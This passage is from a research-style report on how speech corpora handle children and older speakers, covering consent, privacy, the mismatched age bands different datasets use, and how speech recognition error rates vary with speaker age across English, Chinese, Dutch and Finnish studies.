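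### Reaching older speakers

No law like COPPA limits older people's use of recording websites, but collectors who want many older speakers usually have to go to them, often through care homes, clinics or social services. Home visits for VOTE400, the Korean corpus, reached more than nine times as many older people as Common Voice English has speakers in their seventies, although the team could release only part of the recordings. Recruiting through these services mainly brings in people who need them, such as the people living alone in VOTE400 and the chronically ill speakers in the Carolinas collection.

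Health problems can make recording harder. A speaker with poor hearing may miss spoken questions, particularly over the phone. Someone who tires quickly will need shorter sessions, so each visit yields fewer minutes of speech. A person with advanced dementia may not be able to understand what they are agreeing to, so the collector has to find someone with legal authority to decide for them or leave them out. Leaving them out is easier, but it removes some of the speakers whose speech is likely to be difficult to recognise automatically. These obstacles are plausible, but it's unclear how much each one reduces the amount of speech collected.

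### Privacy and poorer recognition

There are strong reasons not to record children. A voice can identify a person, a child can't judge what might happen to a recording in twenty years, and a parent who later changes their mind can't get back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Voice cloning software adds to the risk because it needs only a short sample.

Leaving children out has drawbacks too. Herron and colleagues note that studies seem to agree that recognisers work less well for children than for adults, while findings on older adults vary. A contributor to the Common Voice thread argued that excluding people under 19 would produce a biased dataset. But it is hard to ask any one family to volunteer, because the recorded child bears the privacy risk while a better recogniser helps all the children who use it.

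Consent rules also protect children unevenly. COPPA applies to services that children use, and it isn't clear that it covers a developer who downloads published videos of children. A developer who asks parents for consent may therefore face more work than one who asks nobody. This is a reason to improve the rules on web audio, but it doesn't weaken the case for asking parents. Recording some children with real consent and limits on access seems better than recording none, because even a few hundred well-chosen speakers are useful for testing and fine-tuning.

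### Collecting with safeguards

Restricting who can download a corpus removes part of the danger. Since October 2025 the Mozilla Foundation has distributed Common Voice only through its Mozilla Data Collective site, where users must have an account and accept terms of service. The Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) bar providers from uploading personal data about anyone under 18 without Mozilla's written approval. To get approval, providers must describe the data, its legal basis, the consents they obtained and their safeguards. Mozilla can then require restricted access, anonymisation or extra security. Under the site's *Privacy Policy*, dataset owners may ask for a user's name and affiliation before granting access. This is a workable way to share a children's corpus, although approval is entirely at Mozilla's discretion.

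The European Data Protection Board has proposed similar safeguards for research in general. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that researchers could combine broad consent, meaning agreement to a general area of research, with dynamic consent, where they ask again as each project takes shape. The safeguards include replacing names with codes and working on the data inside a secure system. Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) describes the text as a draft, open for comment until 25 June 2026, that doesn't specifically cover biometric data, so it is unclear how far it would settle questions about voice recordings.

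Another option is a separate project with its own consent process. In *Age meta data*, a forum thread about researching age from voices, a volunteer pointed out that Common Voice's software is open source, so anyone could run a copy for a group of consenting speakers, including children. Another participant suggested buying recordings from a commercial data provider. The organisers of a public challenge can also collect children's speech with parents' consent for that purpose, release the training recordings only to registered teams, and withhold the test recordings.

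## Why do corpora record age in broad bands, and which bands do they use?

Corpus makers who record speakers' ages usually publish a range instead of an exact age. Privacy and small numbers of speakers explain much of this, and habit probably plays some part. Corpus makers choose the ranges to suit their projects, so the ranges rarely match between corpora. Many other datasets give no ages.

### The bands in use

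Common Voice groups its volunteers by decade of age, but a contributor pointed out in the Mozilla forum thread *Age span for twenties seems to be wrong for "demographics spec"* that the project's code defines "teens" as under 19 and "twenties" as 19 to 29. "Teens" has no lower limit, so a six-year-old would get the same label as an 18-year-old. Another contributor replied that 19 had become "an edge case" because the project's terms require a parent's consent from anyone aged 19 or under. This only partly explains the boundary, because 19-year-olds also need consent but are grouped with people as old as 29.

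Researchers at Meta and Sonos made corpora specifically to compare accuracy across groups of people. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes Fair-Speech, a corpus of voice commands that 593 paid participants in the United States recorded in their own words. *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus in which 1,038 speakers, 328 of them aged 9 to 16, read out requests to a music player.

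The table lists these bands alongside those of JASMIN, four corpora of older speakers, and the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a collection of interviews from several American cities and towns.

| Corpus | Age bands |
|---|---|
| Common Voice | under 19, 19–29, 30–39, then by decade to the nineties |
| Fair-Speech | 18–22, 23–30, 31–45, 46–65 |
| Sonos | 9–16, 17–28, 29–41, 42–54, 55–100 |
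| CORAAL, Washington | up to 19, 20–29, 30–50, 51 and over |
| CORAAL, Princeville and Rochester | up to 29, 30–50, 51 and over |
| JASMIN, children's part | 7–16 overall, with native speakers of 7–11 as one group |
| AISHELL-ASR0060 | 55 and over |
| VOTE400 | 65 and over |
| EARS | 70–99 |
| SeniorTalk | 75–85 |

A 30-year-old speaker shares a band with 23-year-olds in Fair-Speech, 41-year-olds in the Sonos corpus and 50-year-olds in CORAAL. A researcher who has only the band labels can't merge them into matching age groups for any two of Common Voice, Fair-Speech and the Sonos corpus, because no two of these corpora share a boundary between bands.

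The bands also tend to widen with age. Fair-Speech has a five-year band for its youngest adults and a twenty-year band for its oldest. The top band in the Sonos corpus covers 46 years, so a person who is still working and a 95-year-old get the same label.

### One group number, two age ranges

Age bands can differ even within one corpus. In CORAAL, age group 2 means 20 to 29 in Washington, but 30 to 50 in Atlanta, Princeville and Rochester. Mojarad and Tang (2026) used these numbered groups to allow for speakers' age in their statistical models in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*. They ran five recognisers on 10,036 short stretches of speech from 223 CORAAL speakers to test how two features of African American English affect the error rate: dropping the last consonant of a word like "test", and leaving out "is" or "are",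 as in "she happy".

The same age group number can cover different ages in different parts of CORAAL because the grouping changed as the corpus grew. According to the *CORAAL User Guide* by Kendall and Farrington (2018), the Washington interviews have four age groups. The editors wanted less comprehensive samples from the smaller places, so they combined the two youngest groups there, which left three groups and moved each later group down by one number.

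| Group number | Washington | Princeville and Rochester |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 19 | up to 29 |
| 2 | 20–29 | 30–50 |
| 3 | 30–50 | 51 and over |
| 4 | 51 and over | – |

Group 1 is the worst case because its speakers in Rochester and Washington have no age in common. The youngest speaker in Rochester was 24, according to ORAAL, the project that publishes the corpus, so Group 1 there covers ages 24 to 29. In Washington it covers ages up to 19.

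Mojarad and Tang report that groups 2 to 4 generally had lower word error rates than group 1. They warn that this partly reflects differences in place, period and recording conditions, and advise against attributing it to age. The problem affects a large part of their data, since Atlanta, Princeville and Rochester supplied 2,673 utterances (27%) and Washington another 47%. It matters less for their main results, because these concern the two dialect features and use age only as a control.

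Researchers studying age in CORAAL do not need its group numbers, because the files also give each speaker's actual age and year of birth. They can use these to sort all the speakers into the same bands, which is not possible with only the labels from Common Voice, Fair-Speech or Sonos.

### Exact ages and the risk of identification

CORAAL's editors publish exact ages, but Common Voice never collected them. In the forum thread on age metadata, a user called Akeith, whose company wanted to estimate people's ages from their voices, asked for the exact age of each Common Voice speaker, believing that an earlier sample had included them. Volunteers replied that no such data existed because contributors choose a range or leave the question blank. One volunteer said that exact ages would have been a concern because they "could be used to re-identify people in the dataset". A data scientist at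 Akeith's company insisted on having seen the ages but couldn't find the source.

Akeith objected to the privacy argument and saw no reason to hide a speaker's age, because an age isn't a date of birth and can't identify anyone on its own. On this view, a year of birth would be just as harmless.

An age alone does not identify a speaker, but speech corpora never publish an age alone. Common Voice releases it with the voice, a code that links all of one person's clips and, if the speaker gave them, gender and accent. Each extra fact narrows down who the speaker could be, and in small groups a ten-year age band is enough to identify someone. Mozilla's German datasheet lists six speakers in their eighties and one in their nineties, who recorded 55 clips. Its Yoruba datasheet lists a single speaker in each of the forties, fifties and sixties. Someone who knows that a 93-year-old neighbour recorded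 sentences for the German corpus could find that person's clips.

Recording exact ages would increase the risk of identification most for older speakers, because there are so few of them. In Common Voice English, splitting the "twenties" into single years would leave about a thousand speakers in each, while splitting the "eighties" would leave five or six, and fewer if they were also sorted by gender or accent. Users of the corpus must agree not to identify speakers, but that rule protects speakers only if users follow it.

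CORAAL publishes speakers' exact ages despite the risk that they could be identified. Its editors replaced names and other sensitive details in the audio with bleeps and cut some passages entirely, in one case because of a graphic personal story. They also asked participants whether they wanted to be thanked by name, and dozens did. This work takes staff time for every recording, which is feasible for a few hundred interviews but much harder for a website with almost 100,000 English speakers.

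### Willingness to give an age

Another common argument is that people are more willing to tick a range than type in a date of birth. This is plausible, but Common Voice's figures can't confirm it, because the project has only offered ranges. The Mozilla Foundation tells volunteers they may submit clips without stating their age, sex or accent, and that the information helps the project find out who is missing.

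In the corpus, 76.8% of English speakers have no age label. People can record without an account, so many may never have reached the question rather than refused to answer it. Mozilla's English datasheet also has no gender for 78.1% of speakers, so volunteers seem mostly to skip the whole profile, not the age question in particular. Mozilla could test whether people are more willing to give an age range than a year of birth by asking some new volunteers for one and some for the other, then comparing how many in each group answer.

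### Groups with too few speakers

Broad bands also help corpus makers find enough speakers for every group. Sekkat and colleagues combined five age bands with two genders and eight regional or language backgrounds, which makes 80 groups. They set a minimum number of speakers for each so that their statistical tests could detect differences. With 1,038 speakers, each group averages about 13 people. Ten-year bands would have roughly doubled the number of groups and halved the number of people in each.

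A wide age band can still contain very few speakers. In the Sonos test set, speakers aged 55 to 100 made only 2% of the recordings from people with an Asian first-language background. That is about 105 recordings, and an adult in the corpus typically made 193, so they probably come from one person.

Sekkat and colleagues found children under 16 hard to recruit, so they relaxed their minimum requirements for them. The children recorded 96 requests each on average, half as many as most adults.

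Veliche and colleagues had the same difficulty with older speakers. Fair-Speech originally had a band for people aged 66 and over, but they left it out because it contained too few speakers and recordings. The four remaining bands add up to exactly 593 speakers, the size they give for the whole corpus, so the total excludes those older people too. Merging them into a band of "46 and over" would have kept their voices in the corpus, but the label would have seemed to cover people in their eighties when almost everyone in the band was under 66. Dropping the band at least makes the gap easy to see.

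### Ages that somebody guessed

If nobody asked a speaker's age, it can only be estimated. In the forum thread, a volunteer building a tool for checking recordings explained that the tool left age out because a listener can tell a child from a young or an elderly adult but can't hear an exact age. Age is also estimated in collections of face images, 92 of which Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*. In about one in eight of those that gave ages, students or paid online workers had estimated them from people's looks. Some collections used labels as loose as "young" and "old". These estimates can also be biased. Park and colleagues cite a finding that online workers more often labelled men's faces "young" and women's faces "old".

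Speakers in Common Voice, Fair-Speech and the Sonos corpus stated their own ages, though, so guessing doesn't explain the bands in the table of speech corpora. They could presumably have given their ages to the year. Meta's Casual Conversations contains about 45,000 videos of 3,011 people in five American cities. According to *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023), these participants also gave their own age and gender, while annotators labelled their apparent skin tone.

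Guessed ages matter more for speech taken from the internet, because developers often can't ask the speakers how old they are. Anyone measuring how much of Whisper's training audio comes from older people would have to estimate ages from voices, and could expect to distinguish little more than children, adults and elderly people.

### Bands inherited from earlier corpora

Some corpus makers copy the structure of an existing dataset. For *Right the docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people who work with voice data or something close to it. In the preprint, they quote one whose team had reused the structure of a well-known speech recognition dataset unchanged. The team chose that dataset because it was common and, by this person's account, didn't put much thought into the structure. The interview concerned structure in general, not age bands.

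A corpus taken from another corpus has the same age bands. The Artie Bias Corpus, which Sekkat and colleagues describe, contains 1,712 clips from Common Voice's test recordings. Its makers checked the clips by hand but couldn't make the age ranges narrower than the ones volunteers had chosen.

Reusing age bands can also be a deliberate and sensible choice. The CORAAL team interviewed people in Washington between 2015 and 2017 using the same four age groups as for its selection of interviews from 1968 and 1969, so researchers can compare teenagers in the 1960s with teenagers fifty years later. Comparisons by social class are less direct because the team defined its three classes differently for the two periods.

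Copying probably explains little about why age bands differ between corpora. If most corpus makers had taken their bands from the same well-known source, the bands would agree much more often.

### Datasets with no ages

Reviews suggest that most voice datasets do not record age at all, even in broad bands. Reid and Williams checked the documentation of nine voice datasets against a list of 41 items. Eight gave speakers' gender, two gave accent and only one, Common Voice, gave age. Gender is probably documented more often because listeners can often judge it by ear, so a corpus maker can add it without asking the speakers.

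Reid and Williams picked only nine datasets, chosen to be varied rather than typical, and one has a single speaker. Their result is therefore not a reliable percentage for speech datasets in general, but it agrees with the larger review of face images.

Of the 92 face datasets, 24 (26%) gave any information about age. Park and colleagues could download 31 of the 92, and found ages in the files of six. Of the 24, about three in ten stated only the youngest and oldest age, a fifth gave an average, and a quarter used numbered bands, which varied as much as the ones for speech. One dataset had bands of 20–30, 30–45, 45–60 and over 60, so a 30-year-old fits into two. Another's top band started at 31. Only five datasets gave age ranges that clearly included anyone over 65, and only one included anyone over 85.

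Ten of the 24 datasets came with an explanation of why they included ages. The most common reason was to support work on age itself, such as software that estimates a person's age from a photo. Most of the makers apparently didn't include ages to check whether a system works equally well for everyone.

These figures come from image datasets, most of them more than ten years old, so they are only indirect evidence about speech. Park and colleagues ask whether audio datasets have the same gap for older adults, but they didn't study this.

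They recommend that collectors who meet people in person record the exact age. Where privacy rules prevent this, they suggest using the age categories of a national census and defining any other categories used. Census categories would let researchers compare a speech corpus directly with the population. Common Voice's "sixties" label doesn't allow this for people aged 65 and over, because it also covers people aged 60 to 64.

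## How accurately are children and older adults recognised compared with other adults?

Most speech recognition systems make more errors on children than on adults. For older adults, the studies conflict. In some, errors rise with age, while in others, people over 45 are recognised more accurately than people of 20. Two families of systems even gave opposite results on the same recordings. Much depends on whom the researchers counted as old, whether those people were reading or chatting, and which system was used.

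### Seven systems on English and Chinese speakers

Tay and colleagues designed their benchmark, WildASR, so that each part tests one difficulty, such as echo, accent or age. The age part covers only English and Chinese because good recordings of children and older people are scarce in Japanese and Korean, the benchmark's other languages.

The English-speaking children come from two public datasets, one of which mixes spontaneous speech with set sentences. The English-speaking "older adults" are people aged 50 and over from GLOBE, a speech synthesis dataset of selected and cleaned-up Common Voice recordings. The Chinese children are aged three to five and come from ChildMandarin, while the Chinese older adults are aged 75 to 85 and come from SeniorTalk. Each English group has 300 clips and each Chinese group has 1,000. The English clips total only about 20 minutes for children and 30 minutes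 for older adults.

The table gives word error rates for English and character error rates for Chinese, so the English and Chinese columns aren't directly comparable.

| System | English, children | English, 50 and over | Chinese, children of 3–5 | Chinese, 75–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.2% | 0.7% | 55.3% | 41.4% |
| Whisper Large V3 (OpenAI) | 21.7% | 0.2% | 52.0% | 34.0% |
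| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25.1% | 1.8% | 58.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio (Alibaba) | 26.7% | 1.5% | 23.4% | 18.6% |
| Nova 2 (Deepgram) | 27.4% | 2.9% | 54.4% | 51.6% |
| Scribe V1 (ElevenLabs) | 29.3% | 0.8% | 65.1% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe (OpenAI) | 29.4% | 1.1% | 39.9% | 36.0% |

All seven systems did worse on children than on older adults in both languages. In English, the lowest error rate for children was six times the highest for people over 50.

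The gap between children and adults depends on which adult speech is used for comparison. The seven systems average a 25.4% error rate on the English-speaking children, which is 21 points above their average on English sentences read aloud (4.1%) but only about 5 points above their average on English conversation (19.9%). Some of the children were reading and others were talking freely, so the fair comparison lies in between. The gap in Chinese is large on either comparison. The systems average 49.8% for the children and 39.5% for the older adults, against 14.6% for Chinese conversation.

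Tay and colleagues also checked whether the recordings were simply hard to understand. Independent annotators, who heard the samples in random order, had an average error rate of 4.7%, which suggests that most of the speech is clear enough for a person to transcribe. The average covers the whole benchmark, including noisy and cut-off clips as well as age groups, so it doesn't show how well adults understand three-year-olds.

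Tay and colleagues also generated artificial child speech from the transcripts of the real recordings. Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7% on the artificial voices and 21.7% on the real children. The words were identical, so vocabulary and grammar can't account for the 18-point difference. The researchers found that the artificial voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real children. The artificial audio probably also lacked background noise, which would explain some of the difference. A developer who tested only on artificial child voices would badly underestimate the errors on real children's speech.

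Gemini's error rates depended more on the wording of its instructions in Chinese than in English. General-purpose models such as Gemini need a written instruction to transcribe, and Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same instruction in ten different wordings. The standard deviation of its error rate across these wordings was 46.1 percentage points for Chinese children and 8.3 for Chinese older adults, but at most 0.6 for either group in English. Gemini's 58.6% error rate on Chinese children could therefore have been far higher or lower with another wording.

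### Children and older adults in online videos

In *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested systems on a much larger set of YouTube speech, with about ten hours each of children and older adults in English and in Chinese. They favoured spontaneous conversation over reading and narration, and recent videos over old ones, since developers are less likely to have trained on recent videos. They kept background noise and some overlapping voices as long as the main speaker was clear enough to transcribe.

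The lowest English error rates were 17.9% for children and 13.5% for older adults, each from a different Alibaba model. Of the 14 systems tested on English, 13 had higher error rates for children than for older adults. The exception was GPT-4o Transcribe, at 35.9% for children and 36.9% for older adults.

In Chinese, error rates hardly differ between age groups for the most accurate systems, and the choice of system matters much more than the speaker's age. The top five systems, all from Alibaba and ByteDance, had character error rates between 9.3% and 10.3% for children and between 9.1% and 10.4% for older adults. Whisper Large V3 had 26.0% for children and 21.2% for older adults.

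The benchmark has no matching recordings of working-age adults, so it can't show how much worse recognition is for children or older adults than for other adults. The closest comparison it offers is a set of English videos on twelve subjects, from farming to law, where the best system's error rate ranged from 4.9% to 9.1%. Whisper Large V3 averaged 8.8% on these videos, against 16.7% on the older adults and 21.2% on the children. Error rates about 2 and 2.4 times as high suggest a real disadvantage for both groups, but part of the gap may arise because people who make videos about law or medicine speak more carefully and own better microphones than families filming their children.

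Accent can also affect error rates as much as age does. On the benchmark's accented English, the best error rate was 7.0% for Indian speakers and 23.7% for Scottish speakers. A few more Scottish speakers in one age group than in the other could create or hide a gap of four points.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about older English speakers

Two systems, Whisper Large V3 and GPT-4o Transcribe, appear in both benchmarks, which makes the disagreement easy to see.

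| System and group | WildASR | GigaSpeechBench |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, English-speaking children | 21.7% | 21.2% |
| Whisper, English-speaking older adults | 0.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe, English-speaking children | 29.4% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe, English-speaking older adults | 1.1% | 36.9% |

The results for children are fairly close to one another, although the recordings have little in common. For older adults, Whisper's error rate is about 80 times higher in one benchmark than in the other, which is too large a difference for ageing to explain.

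Part of the reason is that WildASR counts anyone aged 50 or over as an older speaker. In Common Voice English, only about 8% of the clips from speakers in that age range come from people aged 70 or over. If GLOBE has a similar mix, roughly 275 of the 300 clips come from people in their fifties and sixties. Tu and colleagues give no age boundary. They chose channels for their benchmark using titles, descriptions, comments and information about the uploader. Channels that stand out as featuring older people probably feature people well past 50, so Tu and colleagues' speakers may be considerably older than WildASR's, though this is a guess.

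Another difference is that the GLOBE clips are read speech, while the YouTube speakers are mostly in conversation. Tay and colleagues' own English tests found a 16-point difference between reading and conversation, which is about as large as the entire gap between the benchmarks for Whisper.

Selection probably matters as much as either of these. Tay and colleagues hand-picked clips in which the ageing of the voice was the main difficulty, so that dialect would not distort the results. The seven systems had an average error rate of 1.3% on these clips, lower than their 4.1% on general English sentences read aloud, even though the clips should have been harder than average. This is probably because cleaning removed nearly everything else that causes errors.

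Results from ordinary Common Voice recordings support this. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports a word error rate of 9.7% for Whisper Large V3 on Common Voice clips from speakers in their fifties, almost fifty times its rate on the WildASR selection. Different rules for cleaning up the text before scoring could explain a little of this gap, but hardly all of it. WildASR therefore shows that current systems transcribe clear, short, read sentences from people in their fifties and sixties almost perfectly, but it is weak evidence of how well they transcribe an 80-year-old describing a hospital visit.

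In both benchmarks, most systems had trouble recognising conversational speech from older Chinese speakers. However, the WildASR error rates may overstate the effect of age, because its clips of older Chinese adults last less than two seconds on average, and very short clips give a system little context. In another part of WildASR, which used Chinese clips of fewer than six characters, error rates ranged from 21% to 58%.

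In both benchmarks, the microphone, accent, subject and style of speaking change along with the age group, so neither can isolate the effect of a speaker's age. That requires people of different ages doing the same task in similar conditions. The Sonos recordings come closer, since children and adults both read requests to a music player. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) used these recordings in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* to test how well a simple classifier could identify individual speech sounds from the internal representations of six speech models. To isolate age, they left out non-native speakers and speakers with an ethnicity label. The gap between children and adults was 2.7% to 4.2%, compared with under 1% between men and women.

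So an age gap remains when the task and recording quality are much the same. But this gap is in identifying single sounds, which doesn't translate directly into word error rates. The children in Sonos are 9 to 16, and younger children may differ from adults much more.

### Dutch children, teenagers and older adults

In an earlier Dutch study, *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition*, Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of recogniser on 423 hours of speech from people aged 18 to 65 in the Netherlands. They tested both on the JASMIN corpus, in which children of 7 to 11, teenagers of 12 to 16 and adults of 65 and over all read texts aloud and talked to a machine. These are the word error rates for native speakers from the Netherlands with the hybrid recogniser, which has separate components for speech sounds and word sequences.

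| Group | Speakers | Reading | Talking to a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 7–11 | 71 | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Teenagers, 12–16 | 63 | 14.0% | 22.8% |
| Adults, 65 and over | 68 | 18.6% | 30.6% |

The other recogniser, a single end-to-end network, gave nearly the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on one design. Both systems were significantly worse on children and on older adults than on teenagers. Recognition was worst for children when people were reading, but it was about as bad for older adults as for children when they were talking to a machine.

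JASMIN has no native speakers of working age, so teenagers are the reference group. The training speakers were all 18 or over, yet the systems transcribed teenagers best, probably because teenagers' voices are close enough to those of adults. Seven-year-olds' voices evidently differ too much from adults' for the systems to transcribe them as accurately.

Feng and colleagues listened informally to a few of the children and suggest that loud voices and hesitant reading raised the error rate for read speech. The transcripts may also have contributed. One of the researchers noticed that the transcribers seemed to correct children's slips more readily than those of non-native adults. If a child says the wrong word and the transcriber writes the right one, a system that correctly recognises what the child said is scored as wrong.

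Gender mattered most among the oldest speakers. On read speech, the error rate was 22.0% for men aged 65 and over and 16.9% for women of that age, a gap that was statistically significant only for the end-to-end system. Boys and girls had almost equal error rates. Two-thirds of the older speakers were women, which lowers the group's error rate in the table to 18.6%. With equal numbers of men and women, it would be about 19.5%.

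Region affected the results even more. This table shows the hybrid system's error rates on read speech. The transitional region lies between the west and the outlying provinces, and Flanders is the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

| Region | Children, 7–11 | Teenagers, 12–16 | Adults, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | – | 14.0% | 17.2% |
| Transitional | 23.8% | 15.7% | 19.0% |
| North | 28.3% | 13.7% | 13.3% |
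| South | 25.6% | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| Flanders | 35.3% | 30.1% | 22.5% |

The system recognised older adults as accurately as teenagers in the north. In the south, it recognised them as poorly as children, 11 points worse than teenagers. In Flanders, whose speech was missing from the training data, it transcribed people over 65 better than teenagers. The measured effect of old age therefore depended on the region studied.

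Each Dutch region has only 16 to 18 older adults, and the gender mix differs between regions. The northern group has 13 women and 4 men. Gender can't fully explain the regional differences in accuracy, however, because the error rate was 12.6% for northern women and 22.4% for southern women. Older people in some places may have kept stronger regional accents than teenagers, but the study didn't measure accent strength.

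In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) used JASMIN again to test nine newer systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI and three models of their own. They also tested the systems on speech from a man with a severe speech impairment. Overall accuracy differed a good deal between systems, but the pattern across groups was similar. For most systems, language proficiency and severe speech impairment affected accuracy more than demographic factors or region did.

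Zhang and colleagues count children under language proficiency, together with non-native speakers, so their conclusion about age is compatible with much lower accuracy for children. They also found that companies' updates don't always improve accuracy or narrow the gaps between groups, so a newer version of a system won't necessarily understand children better.

### What ageing does to a voice

With age, the vocal folds tend to become thinner and stiffer, and the breath that drives them weakens. Doctors call the resulting voice changes presbyphonia. They can make speech quieter, breathier, hoarser and slower, and can also give the voice a tremor, as Tay and colleagues note. Women's voices also tend to get lower in pitch, while very old men's tend to get higher.

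These changes can affect a recogniser in several ways. A quiet voice stands out less from background noise. Breathiness adds a hiss, which blurs the frequency patterns that distinguish vowels. Slow speech makes each sound last longer than it usually did in the system's training data.

Two experiments suggest how much slow speech and pauses matter, although neither was about ageing. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) sorted Indian telephone conversations by speaking rate. One system, Indic Conformer, had an error rate of 27.6% on the slowest quarter of clips, 24.8% on clips at a moderate pace and 27.5% on the fastest quarter. Pauses can be much more damaging. Tay and colleagues inserted 0.2 or 0.4 seconds of steady noise between fragments of speech. The average error rate on English conversation rose from 19.9% to 87.6%, because long stretches without speech can lead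 a system to invent words. On read sentences it rose only from 4.1% to 6.7%. Real pauses differ from inserted noise, but an older person who stops often in a noisy room might have a milder version of the same problem.

Researchers have not agreed on an age at which voice ageing starts to affect recognition. Feng and colleagues suspect that less precise articulation plays a part, especially in speakers over 75, but they didn't report results for those speakers separately. Herron and colleagues merged the adult bands below 55 in the Sonos data, partly because research on voice ageing gave little reason to expect those bands to differ much. They dropped the 55-to-100 band because its speakers are probably too varied to treat as one group. Together, these choices suggest that the changes that affect recognition mostly appear between the mid-fifties and the mid-seventies. The changes also vary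 from person to person. For example, a healthy singer of 80 may have a clearer voice than a heavy smoker of 60.

If this is right, a group that starts at age 50 contains mostly people whose voices have hardly changed, so its average could easily look normal even though a minority's voices have changed a lot.

### Studies of adults that point in different directions

A recogniser tested on Finnish parliamentary speech had a higher error rate, on average, for older speakers of both sexes. In *Finnish Parliament ASR corpus*, Virkkunen, Rouhe and colleagues (2022) compiled over 3,000 hours of speeches and debates by 449 speakers. To analyse errors, they trained the recogniser on only 100 hours and ran it on the speakers they had left out. The overall error rate was 23.3%.

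The 100 hours contained slightly less speech from older speakers than the whole corpus does, and Virkkunen and colleagues say that this may partly explain the result. It may not be the full explanation, because women supplied only 22% of the training speech in the same experiment, yet the system transcribed them better than men in every age group.

The official transcripts could also be at fault. Parliamentary staff edit out hesitations and repetitions, and they replace colloquial forms with written ones, such as "me menemme" for the spoken "me mennään" ("we go"), so a recogniser that writes down the colloquial form is marked wrong. If older members speak less like the written language than younger ones, this editing would inflate their error rates, but the study didn't test this. Its speakers are also practised, working politicians, so its results are weak evidence about frail people of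 85.

Bhogale and colleagues found the reverse in India, where speakers aged 18 to 22 had higher error rates than those aged 46 and over. They tested 14 systems on unscripted conversations in 15 languages, recorded by 36,691 people in numbers proportional to each region's population. They call the demographic differences small. With this many speakers, chance is unlikely to explain the pattern, but they recruited people through an online community and had them record over the internet, so the oldest group probably includes many 50-year-olds who are comfortable with a smartphone and few 80-year-olds.

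The young adults may also have mixed more English into their speech, which Bhogale and colleagues suggest is why high earners had slightly higher error rates. If so, the result would reflect vocabulary more than voice. The scoring accepts several spellings of English words, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

The conflict between the results from Finland and India is hard to resolve because they differ in language, task and system. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* provides a more informative comparison because nine models transcribed the same recordings. The table gives word error rates for six of the models on Fair-Speech, Meta's corpus of voice commands. Granite-Speech is IBM's model and Canary-Qwen is NVIDIA's.

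| System | 18–22 | 23–30 | 31–45 | 46–65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium | 4.8% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 11.8% |
| Whisper Large V3 | 5.0% | 5.8% | 7.4% | 11.4% |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 5.3% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 11.4% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.8% | 4.7% | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 4.3% | 4.9% | 8.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 3.5% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 2.8% |

The two larger Whisper models make steadily more errors as speakers get older, with the most on the 46-to-65 group. Both Qwen3 models make the fewest errors on these same speakers, so the apparent effect of age depends on which model is tested. The smallest Whisper model makes slightly more errors on 31-to-45-year-olds (13.4%) than on the oldest group (12.8%).

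The recordings are the same in each column, so the reversal has to come from the systems. Whisper and the Qwen3 models differ in design and training data, and the study can't fully separate the effects of these differences. Canary-Qwen, which also contains a Qwen language model, falls between the extremes, so a Qwen language model alone doesn't produce the good results for older speakers.

Age may not be the cause of these differences at all. Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 9.4% on the white speakers in this corpus and 3.3% on the Asian speakers, while Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had 2.8% on both groups. If the 46-to-65 band contains a large share of white speakers, some of the apparent effect of age would come from whatever raises Whisper's error rate on those speakers. Checking this would require error rates for each age group within each ethnic group.

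The models diverge in the same direction on Common Voice as on Fair-Speech, though by much less, which makes the pattern less likely to be a quirk of one corpus. Most of the nine models did worst on teenagers and people in their twenties, and best on people in their forties or fifties. But from speakers in their forties to those in their fifties, the error rate of Whisper Large V3 rose from 7.4% to 9.7% and the two smaller Whisper models also got worse, while both Qwen3 models improved a little, the larger one from 5.4% to 5.2%.

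### How firm the findings are

Speech recognition systems clearly make more errors on children than on adults. The evidence covers English, Chinese and Dutch, read and spontaneous speech, and systems from many companies. The best Chinese systems come closest to an exception, but they recognise children and older adults about equally well, and may still recognise both groups less well than working-age adults. The size of the gap is much less certain. In the English part of WildASR it ranges from 5 to 21 points, depending on whether the comparison is with adults chatting or reading, and these averages do not separate three-year-olds from eleven-year-olds.

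There is no comparable general finding for older adults. There is good evidence that the two systems Feng and colleagues trained recognise Dutch speakers over 65 less accurately than other adults, and a similar gap is plausible for the older people in online videos. But many speakers in their fifties and early sixties are recognised as accurately as other adults, or more accurately, particularly by the Qwen3 models. A claim about how well recognisers work for "older people" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the system, the language and the age at which the group begins. None of these studies reports a separate error rate for people over 85.

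## How does accuracy change as children grow?

A single error rate for "children" can combine four-year-olds who are still learning to pronounce words with 15-year-olds whose voices are almost adult. Recognition errors fall steeply between the ages of about five and ten, and much more slowly after that. Two studies of the same American corpus found this pattern, one for children reading prompts and the other for children talking freely. How much errors fall depends heavily on the task and the recognition system.

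### Why young children's speech is hard to recognise

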